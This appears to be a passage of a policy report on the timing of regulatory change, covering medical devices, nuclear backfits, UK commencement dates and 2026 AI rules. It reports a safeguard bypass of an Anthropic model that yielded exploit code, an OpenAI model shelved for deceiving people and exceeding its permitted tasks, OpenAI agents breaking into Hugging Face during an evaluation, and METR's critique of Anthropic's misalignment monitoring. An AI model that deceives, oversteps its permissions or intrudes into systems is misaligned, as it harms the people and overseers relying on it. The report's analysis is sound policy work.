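| October 2023 to February 2024 | 2,763 |
| February to June 2024 | 5,793 |
| June to October 2024 | 2,015 |

Applications roughly doubled in the months around the deadline and then fell back. This 2024 surge is the most reliable feature of the data, as a second series in the same study shows almost the same peak, at 5,563. The two series differ for some other periods, partly because notified bodies changed how they counted. For example, one shows an increase of 4,431 between February and June 2025, while the other shows only 845.

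Many manufacturers also applied too late for the original deadline. Most notified bodies now take more than a year to issue a certificate after signing a contract, so a company that expected its old certificate to expire in May 2024 should have applied by early 2023. By October 2022 notified bodies had received 8,120 applications, less than a third of the total by June 2024. These totals include requests to change existing certificates, so they overstate the number of devices still waiting.

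Manufacturers did not choose all of this delay. Citeline's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing* describes notified bodies as long under pressure to do more assessments than their resources allowed. They rarely cited a lack of resources when refusing an application, but they may have turned companies away before any formal application. Manufacturers were also slow once the process had begun. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that they accounted for 58% of the time certification took, and notified bodies for 42%. In the 2026 survey, only 14 of 52 notified bodies said more than half of the submissions they received were complete.

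The figures don't establish whether manufacturers waited because they expected another postponement or because people tend to leave paperwork until it is due. But the application deadline attached to the extension seems to have worked. The EU gave manufacturers roughly three and a half to four and a half more years to obtain a certificate, depending on the device's risk, but only about 14 months to apply, and thousands of applications arrived in time. Without that deadline, the same rush might have happened in 2027.

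RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study for the European Commission in which more than half of device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the complexity of the rules. Patients benefit if the withdrawn products were unsafe, but if companies dropped safe devices because they sold too little to justify a new certificate, doctors have fewer options without any improvement in safety.

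The postponements probably put companies that complied early at a disadvantage. Suppose one manufacturer obtained its new certificate in June 2021 and a competitor kept its old one. The first company paid for testing and assessment years earlier. Certificates under the new regulation last at most five years, so it had to renew in June 2026, while its competitor could keep selling under the old certificate until the end of 2027 or 2028. The first company may also have benefited, for example by avoiding the queue in 2024 or reassuring hospitals. The official counts cover applications and certificates but not costs or sales, so they can't show whether early compliance was a loss overall.

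## What AI companies have done under changing rules

The EU has postponed deadlines for AI companies, as it did for medical device makers. In June 2026, a US order that took effect immediately forced one AI company to withdraw a product three days after launching it. AI developers also write and revise their own safety rules. However, the record of what AI companies have done under changing rules is short and comes mostly from company statements, news reports and interviews. Nobody has compared AI companies whose rules changed at different rates.

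### The rules since 2024

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets duties for two main groups. Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must document their models, and providers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have more duties, including testing and human oversight. American rules have come from individual states and the president.

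| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | EU | The AI Act enters into force, with duties beginning in stages |
| January 2025 | US | President Trump revokes President Biden's 2023 order on AI |
| August 2025 | EU | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| January 1, 2026 | California | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents |
| June 2, 2026 | US | An executive order calls for voluntary early access to the most capable models |
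| June 12 to 30, 2026 | US | Export controls apply to two Anthropic models |
| July 27, 2026 | EU | An amendment postpones most duties for high-risk systems |
| August 2, 2026 | EU | Most transparency duties begin |
| December 2, 2026 | EU | New bans begin, and older generative systems must mark their output as artificial |
| January 1, 2027 | New York | Start date of a law similar to California's |

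The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties shortly before they were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025. Negotiations failed on April 29, and a deal followed on May 7, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The law firm Garrigues notes that the official text appeared on July 24, nine days before the old deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

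One reason for the delay, according to the final text from the Council of the EU, was that the technical standards companies needed were late. That is a better reason than industry reluctance, since a company can't easily build to an unfinished standard. But when the EU extended medical device certificates, it also set an early deadline for applying. The AI amendment has no such intermediate step, so a company can try to do nothing until the autumn of 2027.

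The postponement matters less to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Steptoe, another law firm, notes that the amendment did not defer these developers' existing duties. The amendment also expanded the powers of the AI Office, which supervises them. It banned the use of AI to generate sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent, and softened a duty to train staff, so a count of amendments would record several different changes as one.

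California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is largely a management-based rule, because it requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes broadly similar duties.

The American executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) asked agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

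The table lists seven dates between January 1 and December 2, 2026 on which binding rules began, changed or ended for a company such as Anthropic. Four were publicly known well in advance. The other three, when the export controls were imposed, eased and lifted, came within 18 days. In the tax experiment by Barinas-Forero and colleagues, advance notice seemed to matter more than the number of steps. If that holds for AI companies, the three export control changes may have done more harm than the rest of the year's changes.

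### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was released to the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners inside the United States (Kahn, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Unlike the GDPR, the order had no transition period.

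The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

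The new classifier was a real change to a product, made within 18 days, and an inspector could test it. It is less clear whether it reduced the risk. Anthropic reports that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. It had also set Fable's safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it says the Amazon technique only got into that margin. If Anthropic is right, the classifier mostly blocks help that attackers could get elsewhere, and it interrupts more programmers doing ordinary debugging.

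Anthropic has an interest in making the original flaw look minor, but it disclosed the new safeguard's extra false alarms despite also having an interest in praising that safeguard. If its account is right, the order led to prompt technical work on the problem the government had noticed, which may not have been the most important one. Most of Fable's protection did not come from the order. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had already doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams, though it did not describe what work those people stopped doing.

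Anthropic became more cooperative afterwards, promising the government earlier access to important models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which hostility from the administration could have obstructed. The promises may therefore reflect commercial pressure as much as a stronger commitment to safety, though earlier testing could be useful whatever the motive.

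Anthropic also began drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, meaning a technique that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among its partners in this. The draft has four criteria:

- how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily an attacker could find it

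By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these. Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity predicts that companies will fill in vague requirements in this way. Anthropic has said it hopes the scale will become a basis for industry-wide rules. The scale could still be good, since these companies know the technology, and in June no agreed scale existed. But a government that adopted it without testing it would let the companies decide which of their own failures matter.

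### A delayed launch and an unpublished framework

On June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news because the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a news report that the government approved a broad release on July 8. This is clear evidence that official action delayed a launch, although the approval came less than two weeks after the limited release.

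OpenAI had no legal duty to agree to the delay. The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the Trump administration, argues that the export controls worked as a threat to every other developer. This seems plausible because OpenAI could see what might follow a refusal. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. A count of binding rules would omit this delay, just as it would omit the NRC's informal requests to utilities.

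The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published October 13 in the legal publication Lawfare, lists uncertainties, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the think tank's analysis, so the two sources are not independent. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details.

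Keeping the exact test secret makes it harder for a company to train a model to score just below the threshold, which is consistent with the formal model of concealed rewards. But the order allows agencies to share assessments with developers, so the leading companies may know a lot about the framework while smaller competitors and the public know very little. Engineers who haven't seen the requirements also can't design models to meet them.

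The industry reactions reported in June came mainly from people who represent or advise AI companies. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), relaying Politico, quotes Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, on the need for a formal process instead of one-off decisions. An adviser to several developers described them as "walking on eggshells". Companies were reluctant to ask the White House what its policy was, in case it responded with export controls. Kleizen found a link between repeated reorganization and employees keeping quiet, and something similar may happen between a company and its regulator. Companies that become afraid to ask questions may also hesitate to report problems.

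Some of the alarm proved excessive. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, described an almost complete moratorium on new releases, but within about two weeks Fable was back online and GPT-5.6 had permission for a broad launch.

### Companies' own safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a test version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Both documents name abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards such a model would need. The companies first adopted these frameworks voluntarily, but California law now requires large developers to have one and comply with it.

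Between September 2023 and February 2026, Anthropic released four revised versions. OpenAI released its first full revision in April 2025. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the main changes in each version.

| Date | Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Links dangerous abilities more clearly to required safeguards; allows six months instead of three between some tests | Mixed |
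| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Adds a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes; splits the threshold for automated AI research in two | Mostly clarifying |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Adds reports on safeguards; stops tracking persuasion as a risk category; lets OpenAI adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Mixed |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | No longer requires the next level of security to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
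| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Drops the promise to pause, whatever rivals do, if safeguards fall short; adds regular public risk reports | Mixed |

None of the five revisions simply made the rules stricter, though how to classify each one is open to argument. Anthropic defended the longer interval between tests by arguing that rushed tests are worse, which may well be true. A critic could point out that models improve a lot in six months.

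The timing of the May 2025 revision is harder to defend, because it came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which the company applied that level of security. Anthropic may have discovered that no company could yet meet the original requirement. It may also have adjusted the rule to fit a product it was about to sell. Clinical trial sponsors sometimes have good reason to relax a protocol too, but they need an ethics committee's approval, while an AI company's own leaders approve changes to its framework.

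California's law makes framework changes somewhat more transparent. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders can then judge whether the company learned something or just wanted fewer constraints, though they still can't stop the change.

These published versions show what each company promised, but not how its engineers reacted. If a security team spends four months preparing for insider attacks and the company then narrows the requirement, the team might be relieved to have an achievable goal, or might conclude that the company will loosen its rules whenever a launch is near. The second reaction would be a form of crowding out caused by the company itself. No published research tests for it at Anthropic or OpenAI.

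### What 161 studies of AI practitioners found

Much more research covers ordinary AI work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, which appeared in August 2026, reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies involving people who work with AI in industry, all published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" in these studies covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety, so many concern biased hiring or lending software rather than catastrophic risks.

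The reviewers searched several databases, followed citations in both directions and read every study themselves. Interviews were by far the most common method.

| Method | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 |
| Surveys | 28 |
| Workshops | 26 |
| Observing and questioning people at their work | 3 |
| Controlled experiments | 2 |

Some studies used more than one method, but only two controlled experiments were included, so this literature is much better evidence of what practitioners think and report doing than of what causes them to do it. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed, so they know the field but also have some stake in how the field is judged.

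The studies describe a fairly clear change in routines. In the early ones, people often tested for unfair results only after a public embarrassment or because one motivated employee insisted. In studies from 2023 onwards, more companies had specialist staff, regular testing procedures and standard documents, and good documentation counted towards some employees' performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing two unrelated groups, although the practitioners may also have learned what they are expected to say.

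Support from management was much weaker. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies gave responsible AI work less priority than other AI development. Practitioners described small teams, short deadlines and resistance from leaders when a check might delay a launch. Startups had even more difficulty than large companies.

According to the review, these shortages help explain how documentation becomes symbolic. An engineer who has two days to do three weeks of testing may fill in the form, run the quickest test and move on, without any wish to deceive. Practitioners in several studies feared that their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise. Some also found it hard to keep documents up to date because the models changed so quickly. Changing technology caused that problem, but a revised rule would add to the same workload.

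The reviewers suggest that the symbolic compliance Edelman found in employment law may already be developing in AI, but they do not measure how often it happens. Most of the studies also do not test whether a company's products became safer or fairer after it introduced new routines, so the more professional procedures could be substantive in some companies and mostly for show in others.

Several studies found that practitioners used existing or expected regulation to persuade managers to fund their work. Even a law that did not yet apply could lead a company to hire people and write policies. Postponing a law might therefore do harm well before the new deadline. For example, a manager who got funding for five testers because the EU's duties would begin in August 2026 could lose it to another project once the date moved to December 2027. This is only a possibility, since the studies in the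 review predate the postponement.

Uncertainty about what the law means may also cause companies to delay. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* cites studies and surveys linking uncertainty over AI rules to hesitant investment and uneven preparation, but doesn't measure these effects itself. It argues that some uncertainty is unavoidable and even useful, because it leaves room to negotiate what the rules mean. That argument is more persuasive for an open question about testing methods than for a deadline that changes nine days before it arrives.

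The review contains less evidence about frontier developers. Most of its studies concern older systems that sort or predict, not models that generate text or images, and it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that researchers still need to study. None of the findings it summarizes measures the effect of how often rules change.

### A shelved model and a criticized risk report

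In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, an unusually visible sign that its safety tests could affect a major product. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

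Withholding a finished model costs far more than writing a policy, so the decision to withhold one is good evidence that the tests affected releases. OpenAI also stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, which suggests its practice had become stricter in at least some respects since the April 2025 framework revision.

But several other things could explain the decision. A model that goes beyond its instructions is a poor product, and business customers might have rejected it anyway. OpenAI had also just had a serious accident. In July, during a security evaluation, its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such an accident might make a company more cautious even if no rule had changed, and so might the government's growing involvement in releases. The decision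 did not delay OpenAI's plans for long, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The evidence about Anthropic is less reassuring. Its framework led it to publish a risk report concluding that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which its models pursue aims it did not intend. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, assessed that conclusion in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

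METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

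How long a risk stays low depends on why it is low. A plant that is safe because its tank holds very little gas may not stay safe when the owner installs a larger tank. Anthropic's models are becoming more capable, so a method that gives the right answer in July 2026 could give the wrong one a year later.

The review does not show that the risk report was merely symbolic. Anthropic let METR, an outside organization, see unpublished material and criticize the report, which a company interested only in appearances would probably avoid. The report also gave METR something specific to check. But as with the drug plants' quality systems, a detailed procedure is only indirect evidence that the protection behind it works.

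Neither case isolates the effect of changing rules. To isolate it, researchers would need to know what OpenAI would have done with the same model under its 2023 framework, and whether Anthropic's monitoring was better or worse before it revised its policy. The companies have published neither comparison.

### Relocation, legal thresholds and engineers' views

Companies could respond to changing rules by moving, keeping products out of some countries, or building models that fall just outside the law's scope. Public evidence for these responses is very uneven.

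Some companies have kept products out of a market, as with the delays of June 2026. In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would not release a coming version of its Llama model in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute was over the use of personal data under the GDPR, which had not changed since 2018. Uncertainty about how regulators would apply an existing law therefore explains this case better than frequent revision does. Companies lobbying for weaker rules also have a reason to blame regulators in public.

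There is no public evidence that a leading AI developer has moved its headquarters or model training to escape a change in AI rules. Moving may not help much, since the EU's law covers any company that offers its models in Europe, wherever it is based. A developer could more easily withhold a product from one market, as Meta did.

There is no public evidence that a developer has deliberately kept a model below a legal threshold. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and California's law applies to models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup>. A company could in principle stop training a model at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> to avoid the EU's presumption, which would be regulatory arbitrage if the model were just as dangerous as one slightly above the threshold.

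It would be difficult to catch a company limiting a model's training computation to stay below a legal threshold, because developers rarely publish how much they used. Even a low figure would not prove that the company was avoiding the rule. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and attributed this to better returns from a later stage of training. Bank researchers could compare reported risks with actual defaults. Researchers studying AI thresholds would need similar evidence, such as a cluster of models just below the threshold that appeared only after a law took effect.

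The largest gap in the evidence is that no one has published a survey of engineers at frontier developers about how changing rules affect their work, and there is no substantial public testimony from them. The people who spoke about the American measures were executives, lobbyists, advisers and former officials. They can report that a launch was late or a policy unclear, but they are less likely to know whether an engineer who has rebuilt the same safeguard three times still looks for hazards the rules don't cover.

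## When and how to change AI safety rules

There is little evidence from AI companies, so governments have to borrow ideas about timing from other fields. Employment, nuclear and drug regulators have all found ways to limit the burden a rule change places on the people who must carry it out. Hardly anyone has evaluated these methods, so a government that copies them will be relying partly on arithmetic and judgement.

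### What stays fixed and what may change

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* divides the AI Act's requirements into three levels: general legal duties, standards that explain what the duties mean for particular technologies, and the tests and software changes that developers carry out. In a safety rule for frontier models, the general duty might be to find out before release whether a model could help someone cause mass harm, and to reduce that risk. Legislators would rarely need to change this duty. An annex could list the abilities to test for, the accepted tests and the pass marks, and a regulator would update it as models change.

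Numerical thresholds also belong in the annex. The AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, for example, will become outdated as training methods improve. The Act therefore lets the Commission amend the number without new legislation.

Dividing rules in this way should favour real safeguards over tricks designed for one test, as the earlier break-even example showed. The drawback is that a broad duty is vague, so companies can interpret it to suit themselves.

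Even when a duty stays the same, the means of complying with it can change. The EU's duty to protect personal data sent abroad hardly changed between 2000 and 2023, but companies twice lost the legal arrangement they used to meet it. Changes to an annex could cause the same disruption, so they also need predictable dates and advance notice.

Legislators may also have misjudged the duty itself. A scheduled review, for example every five years, would let them correct it without reopening it every year. The OECD's *Way forward* reports that only 31% of OECD countries require periodic evaluation of all or major regulations.

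### Standards that rise without an amendment

When the FDA revised its rules on "current" good manufacturing practice in 1978, it explained that a practice can be current even if most companies have not adopted it, as long as someone has shown that it is feasible and valuable for assuring quality.

Under a similar AI rule, a developer could not justify using an obsolete test just because the annex still listed it. If one company showed that a new test caught dangerous behaviour that older tests missed, its competitors would have to consider using it even before the regulator amended anything.

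When a standard is based on the best current practice, companies may not know what it requires until a dispute arises. In a 1993 case against Barr Laboratories, a federal judge had to decide how a drug manufacturer should investigate a batch that fails a laboratory test and when it may test again. The FDA did not publish final guidance on this until 2006. Such a standard could also discourage an AI company from publishing a better test, because that might raise the standard for its own products.

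No study seems to have compared this kind of standard with one that changes only by amendment. The standard probably works best as a supplement to a test list. The list sets the minimum for developers, and the word "current" stops them from relying on a test they know has failed.

### Codes of practice and sandboxes

The AI Act also uses voluntary codes of practice to fill in the details of its duties. Independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose models, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. Until a formal technical standard exists, developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

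A code is easier to revise than a law, but it can still arrive late. This one was due under the Act by May 2, 2025, but came out on July 10, only 23 days before the duties began. To an engineer preparing for August, that delay mattered more than the code's legal status.

Regulatory sandboxes let a company develop and test a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith will not be fined for breaking the Act during the trial, but it remains liable for any damage it causes. A regulator could also use a sandbox to try out a proposed requirement. If three developers took seven months to set up a new test, the regulator would know that eight weeks' notice was too short.

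The evidence for sandboxes is mostly about money. Economists led by Giulio Cornelli of the Bank for International Settlements found that firms admitted to the UK financial regulator's sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years. This suggests that investors liked the arrangement, but it doesn't show that the products became safer. Firms that volunteer are also likely to be better prepared than others, so a regulator should expect the rest of the industry to take longer.

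*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* warns that settling the details too early could stop regulators from learning through such trials. That is a good reason to let a draft requirement change several times inside a sandbox, but a much weaker reason to keep changing a requirement that already binds everyone.

### How many changes are in progress at once

The average number of changes an organization has in progress equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each takes to roll out. If a change arrives every three months and takes seven months to roll out, the organization has 7 / 3, or about 2.3, changes in progress on average. Seven months is about as long as hospitals in a clinical trial use different versions of a protocol (215 days). If changes arrive only once a year, the average falls to 7 / 12, or about 0.6, and staff have five months without a change after each seven-month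 rollout.

Fixed dates also delay rule changes. The table assumes that a regulator can recognize the need for a change at any time of year and gives seven months' notice so that companies can finish the work before the change binds them. The extra wait is the time beyond those seven months.

| Timing of changes | In progress at once | Average extra wait | Longest extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every three months on average, as needs arise | 2.3 | None | None |
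| Two fixed dates a year | 1.2 | 3 months | 6 months |
| One fixed date a year | 0.6 | 6 months | 12 months |

These figures count a package of changes as one change, which makes the annual date look better than it is. If the regulator saves up four changes and issues them together, and each still takes seven months, the average number of individual changes in progress is still 2.3. Staff would handle all four at once for seven months of the year. An annual date reduces the work only if staff can share tasks between the changes, such as by retraining everyone once, or if the regulator merges or drops some changes while they wait. The British government recognized part of this problem when it first considered fixed dates. The Small Business Service's *Consultation Document* (2004) asked firms whether many new regulations starting on one day would cause practical problems.

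A package of changes may also take longer to implement than a single change. If an annual package takes ten months, the organization has only two months a year without a change under way. If it takes 14, the next package arrives before the organization has finished the last one. CUBE claims that organizations take more than a year on average to implement a change. If that is correct, even annual packages would be too frequent for some organizations.

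The calculation has to be made for a particular organization, because a national total includes many rules that don't affect it. The Small Business Service found that Britain introduced over 3,000 regulations in 2003, but 90% had little or no substantial effect on business. Roughly half of them concerned temporary road repairs or air navigation orders. Changes also differ in size, so a regulator should count them and estimate the hours of work they require.

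America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, has tried to consider this combined burden. It says its commissioners told staff in January 2010 to examine whether the timetable for new emergency planning rules, and for later rules, should depend on what plants were already scheduled to implement. In *Staff Requirements*, the commission's secretary, Vietti-Cook, later told staff to consider how rules, orders and less formal requests together affected companies' ability to focus. Including informal requests matters because utilities had complained about them in the 1980s.

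This process has not prevented a new wave of changes. It provides for considering the combined burden of changes but does not limit it, and the president had ordered this overhaul. In January 2026, *Nuclear power's new rule book* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) called this the American industry's "most volatile regulatory moment yet". On July 1 the NRC (2026) proposed changes to almost every stage of a reactor's life, from design approval to decommissioning. A timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) also lists five proposals published between April 9 and June 26, with further dates from December to the following March. A hospital using radioactive materials and a company designing a small reactor would each face only some of these changes.

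### Fixed dates and notice

Britain began testing common commencement dates in employment law in 2004. New rules would start only on April 6, when the tax year begins, or October 1, when the minimum wage changes. The government later extended the system to most domestic rules affecting business.

The UK Government's *Common Commencement Dates* (2010) describes a system for introducing new business rules on set dates. Each January the government listed the rules it expected to introduce on the next two dates, and departments had to publish guidance 12 weeks before a rule took effect. Even rules that helped business had to wait for these dates, because exceptions would make the system less consistent. Officials could depart from the dates in emergencies, to close loopholes urgently, to remove a significant risk to business, or where waiting would cost far too much.

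The evidence for starting all rules on the same day was weak. The 2004 consultation described "overwhelming support" from small businesses, but that support came from two focus groups. The 2010 guidance said only that the government "hoped" greater awareness would improve compliance. In the tax experiment, students who knew about changes in advance declared more of their income, which supports giving notice but does not show that rules should share a start date.

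The Netherlands copied the British system. The government wrote to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that companies, schools and care institutions liked the idea of fixed dates with reasonable notice. Seven years later, Actal (2014), the government's adviser on regulatory burdens, noted that ministries had followed the system in only 50% of cases, up from 43%. That 50% included cases where a ministry departed from the dates but gave a permitted reason. The figures come from the government's own progress report and cover only what rule-makers did, so they don't show whether businesses complied better.

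British governments have also strayed from their own dates. Personnel Today's *Government confirms move away from current employment law commencement dates* reported that, while Parliament was considering an earlier set of employment reforms, officials planned to introduce some as soon as they were ready. Employment lawyers objected that piecemeal changes would make costs harder to predict and that some employers would miss the changes. In July 2025, the UK Government promised in *Implementing the Employment Rights Bill* (2025) to use the two common dates for most of its new regulations. Forbes Solicitors' *Government issues updated Implementation Roadmap for the Employment Rights Act* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the timetable included changes on April 7, in August and in January 2027.

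More seriously, under the same timetable employers could know a deadline a year ahead and still not know how to meet it. From October 2026 they had to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent sexual harassment, but the government did not expect to specify which steps count as reasonable until 2027. The EU had a similar problem when technical standards for high-risk AI were late. A regulator could avoid this by starting the notice period only when it has published the final test, the guidance and any software developers need to run the test.

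Twelve weeks may be enough to read a rule and update a policy, but companies often need longer to change their systems. The UK Government said in 2025 that preparation "goes beyond 'familiarisation'" and can involve changes to computer and payroll systems. For AI tests, the regulator should base the notice period on how long developers took in trials. However, the hazard continues during the notice period. Companies may also leave the work until the end, so a long notice period should include an earlier deadline, such as a date by which developers must show a working version of the test. The deadline for applying for new medical device certificates seems to have prompted companies to start earlier.

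### Work done under the old version

American nuclear regulation sets out in detail when a company must redo work that met an earlier rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls it a backfit when a new or changed requirement makes a licensed plant alter its equipment, procedures or organization. eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting* also covers new interpretations by NRC staff, so the agency can't avoid the backfit test by reinterpreting a rule instead of rewording it.

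Before requiring a backfit, the NRC normally has to show in a written analysis that the change would substantially increase protection and that the improvement justifies the cost. It must also consider how to schedule the work around other regulatory activity at the plant, along with relevant information on matters such as workers' radiation doses, added plant complexity, and whether the change is interim or final. If NRC staff had used such a test in the 1970s, they might have questioned the thousands of snubbers that made some older plants harder to inspect.

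The NRC does not have to pass this test if a plant is breaking an existing requirement, if the public would otherwise lack adequate protection, or if the agency is redefining what "adequate" means. It still has to document its reasons, but it can do so afterwards if it must act immediately.

A lawsuit helped produce these exceptions. The NRC added the cost requirement in 1985, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged it. An appeals court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, but may consider it for safety measures beyond that minimum, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The NRC issued a revised rule the next year.

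Much therefore depends on where the NRC draws the line between adequate and extra protection. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, it ordered some American plants to have reliable vents for releasing pressure from the containment. An NRC list of such orders shows that it justified this as adequate protection. A year later it ordered vents that could also work during a severe accident, but classified these as an extra improvement worth the cost.

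UCS argues that the NRC has applied the backfit test too restrictively and so rejected worthwhile improvements, including filters for these vents. It accepts some responsibility because its own lawsuit led to the distinction. In January 2019 a majority of the commissioners removed large parts of a proposed rule on extreme accidents, which Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners disagree on final rulemaking in response to Fukushima accident* (2019) attributes to a renewed emphasis on backfit analysis. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 114-159*, the committee chairman had made the opposite complaint, saying that industry had spent more than $4 billion since Fukushima and that NRC staff kept proposing changes they admitted were not justified. None of this shows whether the backfit test makes plants more or less safe.

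A similar test for AI could stop a regulator from making a developer replace a working monitoring system just because a new annex specifies a different one. Exempting existing systems from new rules would usually be less risky for AI than for nuclear power, because companies replace models much sooner than reactors. Models with public weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are an exception, because the developer can't recall the copies. Any new safeguard for them has to be added before release or by whoever runs the model.

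Developers that comply early also need some protection. If the regulator accepts the new test in place of the old one as soon as the new test is published, a company that moves quickly doesn't have to pay for both. That would avoid the disadvantage that early applicants probably faced under the EU's medical device rules.

### A new test for an imagined rule

A hypothetical rule requires developers to test, before release, whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack. Its annex lists tests in which a model works alone. Researchers then show that a group of agents can complete attacks that each agent fails at alone. Developers need seven months to set up a good group test, which requires an isolated computer network and trained staff. The regulator changes the annex every October 1 and gives seven months' notice, so it must announce each year's changes by March 1.

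| Approach | Full test in use if the regulator decides on March 1 | If it decides on April 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate amendment | October 1 | November 1 |
| Annual date | October 1 | October 1 of the next year |
| Emergency order, then annual date | Temporary measure in two weeks, full test on October 1 | Temporary measure in two weeks, full test on October 1 of the next year |

An immediate amendment achieves nothing if the regulator decides on March 1. Developers would be legally required to run a test they couldn't yet run properly, so they would have to delay their models, rush through a poor version of the test or break the rule. If the regulator let them break it, engineers might take the next deadline less seriously.

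With only one date a year, a decision made on April 1 misses the cut-off by a month, which delays the full test by 11 months. Two dates a year would reduce that delay to five months, but there would be more changes in progress.

An emergency order works best if it requires something simpler than the full test. For example, it could limit how many agents a customer may run together, or have a government laboratory run a rough version of the group test before each release. The order would expire after six months unless the regulator published reasons for renewing it. If the decision came on April 1, the regulator would have to renew the order twice before the full test began. One such order a year, taking half a month to implement, would add only about 0.04 to the average number of changes in progress.

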